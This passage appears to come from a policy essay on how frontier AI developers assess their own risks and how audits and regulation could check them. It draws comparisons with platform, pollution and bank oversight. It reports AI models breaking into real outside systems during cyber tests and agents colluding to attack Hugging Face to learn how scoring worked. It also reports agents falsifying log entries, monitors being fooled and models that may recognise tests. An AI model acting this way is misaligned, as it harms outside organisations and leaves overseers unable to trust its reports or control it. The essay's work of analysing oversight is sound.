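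Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration in the version that took effect on 8 July. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research. It also requires that the automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power, be a plausible cause. If models had gained at most 10 points a year on some index before AI began to help, the first condition would require a gain of 20 points a year.

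Anthropic published its next report in August. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. Its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models, so a high score no longer showed the limits of a model's abilities.

METR then examined the August report with much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before offering shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but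 did not take part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

The public can read the threshold and the conclusion but cannot check how one led to the other. Checking requires data on how quickly Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the improvement comes from AI. METR saw a lot of this data, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. Publishing everything might still not have settled the question, since METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

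### What the reviewers could see

Anthropic gave METR different levels of access for different reviews. It provided an unredacted report and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. For a later review of the August report's section on misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), METR had only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

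Anthropic could also have vetoed the misalignment review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November work on automated research, Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose whether the redactions mattered.

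METR gave its own opinion on whether the risk was low, which the platforms' auditors rarely did. But METR has to negotiate its access to a company's data, whereas a DSA auditor has a legal right to it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request an external review, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report.

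METR has also tested Anthropic's monitoring software. According to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026), a researcher spent weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing software with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because a monitor that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A model's equivalent of those notes is its written reasoning, so METR's conclusion depends on that reasoning revealing the attempt.

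### What Anthropic had said about misalignment

Before the incidents became public in July, Anthropic had repeatedly rated the risk from misalignment as very low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described it as very low but not fully negligible. In April 2026, Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, which covers the model's abilities and safety, originally gave the alignment risk as "low" in its summary. Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the rest of the document.

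Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its rating with a series of claims. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to cause harm covertly. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not discovered is very unlikely. Its evidence for this last claim includes experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Finally, Anthropic argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved.

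This is easier to criticise than X's residual risk score, because a reader can see which claim a new piece of evidence affects. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. But some of the safeguards that such arguments rely on may not be working. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had missed a gap in an automated filter for eleven months, and it raised its past rating of chemical and biological risk.

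### The incidents

In the summer of 2026, several developers and a government tester disclosed that AI models had entered or affected real outside systems during security tests. Testers had given the models hacking exercises with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, as is standard in such tests. The table lists the main events alongside Anthropic's ratings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
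| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test, and Anthropic does not notice |
| April | Anthropic rates the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low |
| 25 June | Anthropic corrects its rating for Claude Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack |
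| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents of its own |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 |
| 14 August | Anthropic raises its rating of misalignment risk to "low" |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |

OpenAI made its attack public eight days after it ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. In a 4 August letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cited a Reuters report whose sources said OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week. If the sources were right, OpenAI disclosed the attack soon after discovering it, and its bigger failure was not detecting it sooner.

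Anthropic searched its records and announced its first three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise, copied user data and deleted records. In the third, an internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

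All of Anthropic's incidents took place in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the British incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately allowed internet access, so fixing the partner's configuration would not have prevented it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

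In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it cited the incidents as a reason. A low rating is defensible because the ratings concern catastrophes and none of the incidents was one. Released models also have safeguards that the models in the incidents lacked. But Anthropic's argument relies partly on the tests it runs before releasing a model, and the incidents make those tests less reassuring. In its September assessment, Anthropic admitted that the tests had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

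The earlier documents had described milder versions of the behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business. In the first version of its April report, Anthropic also admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Anthropic had therefore identified much of what later went wrong but underestimated how serious the consequences could be.

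### How Anthropic's account changed

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had attacked real targets, and Anthropic thought they did so because they believed they were in a simulation. Its main evidence was statements to that effect in their written reasoning.

Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company regretted basing such strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own words.

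This also undermines the reassurance from METR's monitoring exercise. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Other safeguards, including monitors that block actions as they happen, did better in the same tests. In a recreation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real case.

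Anthropic found the January incident only because it was preparing records for METR, which it had engaged to investigate the other three. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, but missed the set containing this case. By the time Anthropic found the incident, METR had reviewed its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer who works from the developer's report has little chance of finding an incident the developer missed.

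After the discovery, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) later described milder cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot check its judgement that these cases had minimal impact.

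### What outside investigators found at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine its incident while its own investigation was still under way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days at the company in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, and the third works for Redwood Research and was under contract to METR.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had exercises that could not be solved in the intended way, and they looked for a general way to cheat. The state attorneys general said in their letter that the attack was meant to steal an answer key, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to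 learn how the automated scoring worked. They also found that agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. The investigators saw only small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scoring software, but the investigators could have missed more sophisticated falsification. Auditors who inspect a platform's logs have to worry that the company might have changed them, and when they test AI agents, the agents may have changed the logs too.

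The investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the period it covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July, but both matters were outside the investigation's scope.

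OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. When the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

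METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge worrying that their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and say this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they indicate otherwise.

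### The legal response

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed the attack even though that law did not require it to.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. It had decided the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

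On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Act exempts research, and the models were being tested when they escaped. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

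The exemption looks strongest for the model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI said it was a research model not intended for production. It looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires developers to assess the risks of both developing and releasing a model. If the exemption covered all testing, developers would have the fewest duties when they run their models without safeguards.

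American authorities have turned to other legal powers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot". CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Axios.

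OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. Fortune (2026) reported in August that one expert thought the request could help prevent a catastrophe but could also make it harder for competitors to catch up with OpenAI.

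## Which weaknesses carry over to AI, and what could correct them?

The platforms' record is a guide to AI only if the two sets of duties are similar enough. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, treats them as a single regulatory approach. Under both the DSA and the AI Act, companies look for threats to loosely defined public values, decide which threats to reduce and how, and answer to the Commission. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out one difference. Because the AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, it may miss a weaker model on which many essential services depend. This difference affects which models the law covers but doesn't change a company's reasons for playing risks down.

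### Developers set their own thresholds

Facebook could decide that "timely" meant 72 hours because the DSA didn't define the word. AI developers have less freedom under the Code of Practice, which names four risks that all signatories must assess and requires them to justify their risk tiers to the AI Office. But each developer still chooses how much risk is acceptable, and in California it doesn't need a regulator's agreement.

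The UK gives online platforms a common method for assessing risk. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to assess the risks that different kinds of service pose. Companies then assess their own services, using Ofcom's findings as a starting point.

Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) lists 18 kinds of illegal content, such as terrorism, fraud and intimate image abuse, and asks companies to rate their risk for each as negligible, low, medium or high. Tables describe when each rating is likely to be right. Companies must take account of Ofcom's risk profiles, which list the features most strongly linked to each harm. Every company should consider basic evidence such as user complaints, and add product tests or expert advice if that isn't enough. A company may use its own method, so X could keep its scoring formula in the UK, but Ofcom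 would still expect it to justify a separate rating for each kind of content.

In 2025 Ofcom collected 104 risk assessments, 72 on illegal content and 32 on risks to children, according to Katten's *New year new risk assessment*. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reported "notable issues" in how companies had done them, and many of these issues resemble the problems under the DSA. Wiggin's *What can we learn* describes companies that rated risks as low with little evidence and treated a lack of data as a lack of harm. In 69 of the 104 records, the company did not name the person responsible. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* reports that companies were also weak at explaining how they knew their safeguards worked.

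A common method did not stop companies from rating themselves generously, but it made generous ratings easier to spot. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) notes that no platform rated itself high-risk for showing children content about suicide, self-harm or depression, and that one major platform rated itself low on every harm it analysed. The foundation, a suicide prevention charity, contrasts this with research in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen such content, or content about eating disorders, on six of the largest sites in the previous week. Nobody could make such a simple count from the first DSA reports, because each company used its own list of risks and Google didn't publish most of its ratings.

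Ofcom used the assessments to press for changes. Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) reports that the regulator told 11 platforms it had serious concerns, and all of them sent revised assessments or more information. Snapchat materially improved its assessment of illegal content, so it must now introduce a broad range of safety measures. The Molly Rose Foundation thinks Ofcom was too soft. It notes that Ofcom asked only five platforms to reconsider their risk ratings, and argues that Ofcom tacitly accepted the other platforms' ratings.

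There is no sign yet that the Online Safety Act has made children safer. In November 2026 the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them began. In the uncorrected transcript, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), Jeremy Wright, the minister behind the original proposals, defended the law. He suggested that exposure might be unchanged because new harms appear as fast as companies deal with old ones. That is possible, but the figures would look the same if the duties had achieved nothing. Wright also thought the law allowed Ofcom to do more than it was prepared to do.

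An AI regulator could copy the most useful part of Ofcom's method by publishing tables that link test results to risk tiers. For cyber offence, a table might place a model in a higher tier once it can break into a standard practice network without human help. Two developers with the same result would have to report the same tier or explain the difference. Such a table would also have made it harder for OpenAI to rely on its own later reading of an ambiguous sentence in its framework.

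Ofcom had an easier task than an AI regulator would, however, because it could build its 18 categories from more than 130 existing criminal offences and four years of evidence on how people commit them online. An AI regulator would have no criminal code that specifies how good at hacking a model may be. Tests also go out of date quickly, as Anthropic found when its best research tasks became too easy for its models. The regulator would therefore have to revise its tables far more often than Ofcom plans to strengthen its codes of practice. According to the Molly Rose Foundation, Ofcom will not bring forward further measures until at least late 2027, so it could not enforce them before late 2028.

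### Developers choose who checks them

Platforms choose and pay their DSA auditors. Under the Code of Practice, developers likewise appoint the external evaluators who test their models. California doesn't require an outside check.

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an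 auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

Some plants could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a different system.

| | Ordinary audits (240 plants) | Reformed audits (233 plants) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
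| Who paid? | The plant | A central pool |
| What was the fee? | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year, and 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Did anyone repeat the measurements? | Only near the end, for research, without warning the auditors | Independent engineers repeated a random 20%, and auditors knew they might |

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the legal limit, often with a figure just below it. The reform made such false reports 80% less likely. Several audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully in the reformed audits, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones. Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

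Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They do explain why each change depends on the others. A higher fee alone would not stop a plant from paying the auditor extra for a good report. Repeat measurements alone would still give auditors a reason to be lenient, because plants could choose the most lenient firm. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

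The DSA's safeguards are much like those that failed in Gujarat. They limit how long an auditor may serve and forbid fees that depend on the result, but they let the company choose its auditor. Nobody has shown that the DSA's auditors invented evidence, as some auditors in Gujarat probably did. Gujarat's experience applies more directly to how much effort the DSA's auditors make. A company that wants a cheap audit that causes it no trouble has little reason to pay for experiments on its recommender system when the rules allow the auditor to read documents instead.

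An AI version of the experiment could work for capability tests. A regulator could assign evaluators, pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute, and repeat a random fifth of the tests. The AI Office already has the power to test models itself. But the method depends on measurements that a second team can repeat, such as a chimney reading that an engineer takes again ten days later. Anthropic's judgment that its catastrophic risk is "low" can't be checked this way.

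An AI evaluator who needs a developer's permission to see its data also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, whoever pays. METR took no fee for examining OpenAI's agents, yet its investigators worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting anyone back. AI evaluators therefore need a legal right of access as well as independent funding. Random assignment would also achieve less in AI than in Gujarat, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

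*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed recent proposal for a new system. It would give auditors deep access to confidential information and let them choose their own criteria instead of approving the company's. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable firm. The paper also urges work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. A new body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the one the United States created in 2002 for auditors of listed companies.

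Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they deserve. At Level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. Level 2 requires more access to confidential information and a broader review of the organisation. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and acknowledge that Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

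Labels like these would have helped readers of the DSA audits, who saw the word "positive" whether the auditor had tested a system or only asked a manager about it. But a label doesn't make an auditor independent, and the proposal has far less experimental support than the Gujarat reform. Brundage also has a stake in the proposal, since he launched an institute in January to promote outside audits of frontier models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

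### Self-reported numbers drift

A company's ratings of its own risk can become too favourable even if nobody intends to falsify them. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) measured this in German banks. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. They generally prefer to hold less of it. From 2007, large banks could use their own models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

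Banks moved their loans to the new system one group at a time, so estimates for the same borrower could be compared. A manufacturer might have loans from two banks in the same year. The first bank's estimate of the manufacturer's chance of default already determined how much capital that bank needed, while the second bank's estimate did not yet affect its capital. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. If the second bank put the chance of default at 1%, the first would put it at roughly 0.71% to 0.78%.

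Behn and colleagues calculate that banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates. The gap was widest where banks were short of capital and where the rules gave them the most discretion. The banks also charged similar or higher interest on the supposedly safer loans, which suggests they knew the real risk.

However, the banks do not seem to have lowered their old estimates, which did not change significantly when existing loans moved to the new system. The underestimation was much worse for loans the banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result. They acknowledge that other explanations are possible but think the most natural one is that banks used their discretion to save capital.

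AI developers could have an even stronger incentive than platforms to underestimate risk. When X rated a risk "medium" instead of "high", the DSA did not automatically require anything different. The Code of Practice is stricter because of its stopping rule, under which a rating can decide whether a developer has to add safeguards or delay a model. A lower rating can therefore save the developer months, which gives it more reason to interpret its tests generously.

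The error would also be harder to discover. Enough borrowers default each year for researchers to compare banks' estimates with actual defaults, but no such record exists for AI-enabled pandemics or for people losing control of a model. Outsiders can look for other evidence of what a company believes, as Behn and colleagues did with interest rates. A developer's statements to investors are one possibility, because a company that hides a serious risk from its shareholders can face lawsuits. Anthropic, for example, warned investors that it might soon reach its threshold for accelerating AI research.

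One remedy is a simple rule that doesn't depend on a company's own estimates. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) point to the advantages of the leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, however safe the bank believes them to be. The nearest equivalent in AI law is the computing threshold. Legislators could require an outside test of every model above it and remove the exception for models that the developer considers "similarly safe".

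Such a rule is hard to game but crude. Hacker and colleagues note that more efficient training has already undermined the AI Act's threshold, because developers can now get more capability from the same computing power. A simple rule would therefore work better as a minimum alongside detailed assessment than as a replacement for it.

Regulators can also take the choice of evidence away from the company. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right*, propose that DSA auditors spot-check samples of platform content before moderation, to see what people try to post, and after it, to see what reaches users. For AI, an auditor could draw random transcripts from a developer's own use of its models. OpenAI's investigators needed this kind of sample because OpenAI had selected the first transcripts they received. The Code already requires random examples from tests, but the developer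 draws them.

### Checkers can decline to judge

Several DSA auditors gave no conclusion on systemic risk because the Commission was already investigating it. AI law avoids this problem only because no AI regime clearly requires an outsider to decide whether a developer has met each of its duties. An external evaluator can therefore submit test results without judging compliance. METR went further and published its own opinion of Anthropic's risk ratings, but it did so by agreement with the company.

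If legislators added DSA-style audits to AI law, the gap would probably reappear. An auditor who followed the accounting firms' guidance would often reach no conclusion on a duty once the Commission had opened an investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic, which is when the public would most want an answer.

Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection, or a safe harbour, for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice. This would help an auditor who fears a lawsuit if the Commission later contradicts its findings, but it would not give the auditor clearer criteria or stop an unhappy client from hiring someone else, as X did after its first audit. The proposal attaches conditions because protection that is too broad would also cover careless auditors.

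If legislators instead forbade auditors to withhold a conclusion, an auditor with weak evidence might pass the client. FTI passed X on researchers' access to data even though X had given it no documented evidence. A duty to run certain tests and publish the results would be safer, because readers could use the results even if the auditor's verdict was wrong.

Graded assurance would also let an auditor who fell short of reasonable assurance report that it had found no breach but had relied mostly on the company's account. Companies might then advertise the lowest grade as a full pass, so the regulator would have to set a minimum grade. These ideas are plausible, but nobody has tested them on auditors the way Duflo and colleagues tested changes to how auditors are paid.

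### Enforcement takes longer than a model generation

Twenty months after Temu's first risk assessment was due, the Commission decided that it was inadequate. Anthropic assessed the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview in April and Claude Mythos 5 by late June. At that pace, it would assess about ten more models in 20 months.

The decision on Temu came late but still helped, because the marketplace was operating and Temu could apply what it learned to its next assessment. By the time a decision about an AI model arrives, the developer may have already replaced the model. If the developer has publicly released the weights, the Commission can order a recall but cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

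The AI Office's emergency power to keep a model off the market is a partial remedy. The office needs timely evidence to use that power, but a developer may submit its full model report after release. Requiring the full report some weeks before release would make the power much more useful.

Simple duties also speed up enforcement, as they did in the TikTok Lite case. An AI regulator could act just as fast against a developer that failed to file its report or to let an outsider test the model. But a developer can satisfy such duties with poor work.

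Regulators can also press companies informally. Ofcom collected the first assessments from 11 platforms in 2025 and had obtained new material from all of them by April 2026. It can also fine companies up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Digital Watch's *Ofcom releases public 4chan decision under UK online safety rules* reports that Ofcom has formally found the online forum 4chan in breach of the duty to carry out a suitable and sufficient assessment. The AI Office also prefers to begin with private discussions. Such discussions can produce quick changes, but unless the regulator publishes what it asked for and what the company changed, outsiders can't tell whether they were productive or lenient.

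Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit conclusions should expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. A serious incident or a more capable version of the model would trigger a new review. The developer would need a new assessment before it could rely on the audit again, and the regulator would not have to prove that the old one was out of date.

### Where AI is easier or harder to check

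In some ways regulators have an easier task with AI than with platforms. There are few frontier developers, and their products are more alike than platforms, which range from encyclopaedias to clothes shops, so one set of tests can serve them all. A developer or regulator can also run those tests before release. Testers can see what difference a model's safeguards make by giving it the same hacking exercise with and without them, whereas nobody can rerun an election without Facebook to see how it affected the result.

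These advantages are greatest for questions about what a model can do. Showing that a model will almost never do something terrible is much harder. If testers run a model 1,000 times and see no dangerous behaviour, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, and only if the tests resemble real use. If people used the model a million times a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 dangerous episodes daily. The Commission could expose Temu by buying a modest number of chargers because so many were faulty. A similar number of tests would probably miss a rare AI failure, and a single such failure could be irreversible.

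A charger also works the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen, whereas an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers built that deception on purpose, but an AI model might learn to do something similar without its developer intending it. Even honest developers and independent auditors could then report misleading results.

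To solve this, testers need exercises that models can't distinguish from real work, and ways to examine what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. Paying auditors more would not be a solution. Realistic exercises can also be dangerous. In the 2026 incidents, some models harmed real organisations after treating them as part of a simulation. Regulators can also study how models behave in ordinary use, but any harm they find will already have happened.

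Another weakness is that outsiders cannot test a model that only the developer's staff can use. Campaigners could test YouTube by posing as a teenager, and consumer groups could buy toys from Temu, because both services were open to the public. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. The Code and California's law both cover some internal risks, but neither clearly gives an independent auditor the right to look for them.

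Secrecy makes all these checks harder. A platform can usually publish its error rates with little danger, but some AI test results could help a terrorist or a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, or using AI to summarise what the company can't share. But such summaries can be slanted, as OpenAI's investigators found when they used a model to analyse their transcripts.

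### The case against stricter checks

Honest audits cost more. In Gujarat, the reformed audit cost almost twice the usual price, largely because the usual price was too low to cover proper measurements. Cost is a weak objection for the biggest AI developers. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which is small compared with the possible fines and the cost of a serious accident. The objection is stronger for smaller developers. In Germany, only the largest banks could afford the complex system for modelling their own risks, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the simpler rules. Complicated AI audits could give the leading companies a similar advantage, so revenue thresholds like California's make sense, as long as they don't exempt a small company with a very dangerous model.

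Spending more money can't quickly produce more experts. The people best able to evaluate frontier models are often those who build them, and the rules that make auditors independent also reduce the supply. For example, Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow fast, but they also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They propose accreditation at several levels, so that an auditor could qualify in cybersecurity without being an expert in biology. If legislators required thorough audits of every developer before enough experts existed, many of those audits would probably become paperwork reviews, as they did for American fish processors.

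Wider access also creates security risks, because each additional person who can reach a model's weights or read instructions for bypassing its safeguards could leak them. This is a good reason to provide controlled access on the developer's premises, but not to let the developer decide which findings an auditor may see. Developers already share secrets under contract with accountants, security testers and potential investors.

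Standards can also come too early. Wright told the Lords committee that British legislators chose a general duty because a list of dos and don'ts would have been out of date almost as soon as they finished it. A list written for AI is even more likely to go out of date that quickly. But Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped develop the British approach, noticed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on what the law specifically mentions, such as taking down illegal content and checking ages. A regulator enforcing a broad duty may still wait for explicit instructions.

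The best compromise is probably for legislators to set in law now the rules that don't depend on the technology, such as who appoints the auditor, who selects the samples and when the full report is due. They can leave the tests and thresholds to a regulator that has the staff and authority to change them several times a year.

### Prior approval and liability

Governments could also rely less on self-assessment. They could require prior approval, so that a developer may not release a model until a regulator agrees it is safe enough, much as a drug company needs permission to sell a new medicine. Any delay would then hold up the developer's release, giving it a strong reason to supply good evidence quickly. Under the current EU rules, a developer can usually sell its model while the AI Office is still examining the report.

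The German banks' risk models understated the risk even though supervisors had approved them in advance, often after waiting for more data. A licence based mainly on a developer's own evidence could fail in the same way, and the developer could then use the licence to defend itself. Approval at release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which took place during testing. To address that danger, a regulator would have to approve training or internal use, which would require far more staff and access than the AI Office has today.

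Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes after that harm has happened. It spares legislators from deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, and it gives the developer a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of. California's lawsuit against OpenAI will test how far existing law can do this. Courts can deal well with harms that victims can prove and companies can afford. But if a company worth €100 billion caused €1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it. The deterrent would therefore be weakest for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are mainly meant to prevent.

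Insurance could make liability more useful before an accident. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to hold explicit cover. Unlike banks, which saved money by underestimating risk, an insurer would lose money by doing so, so its premiums could be a valuable check on a developer's own ratings. But insurers normally set premiums using records of past losses, which don't exist for the rarest and worst outcomes.
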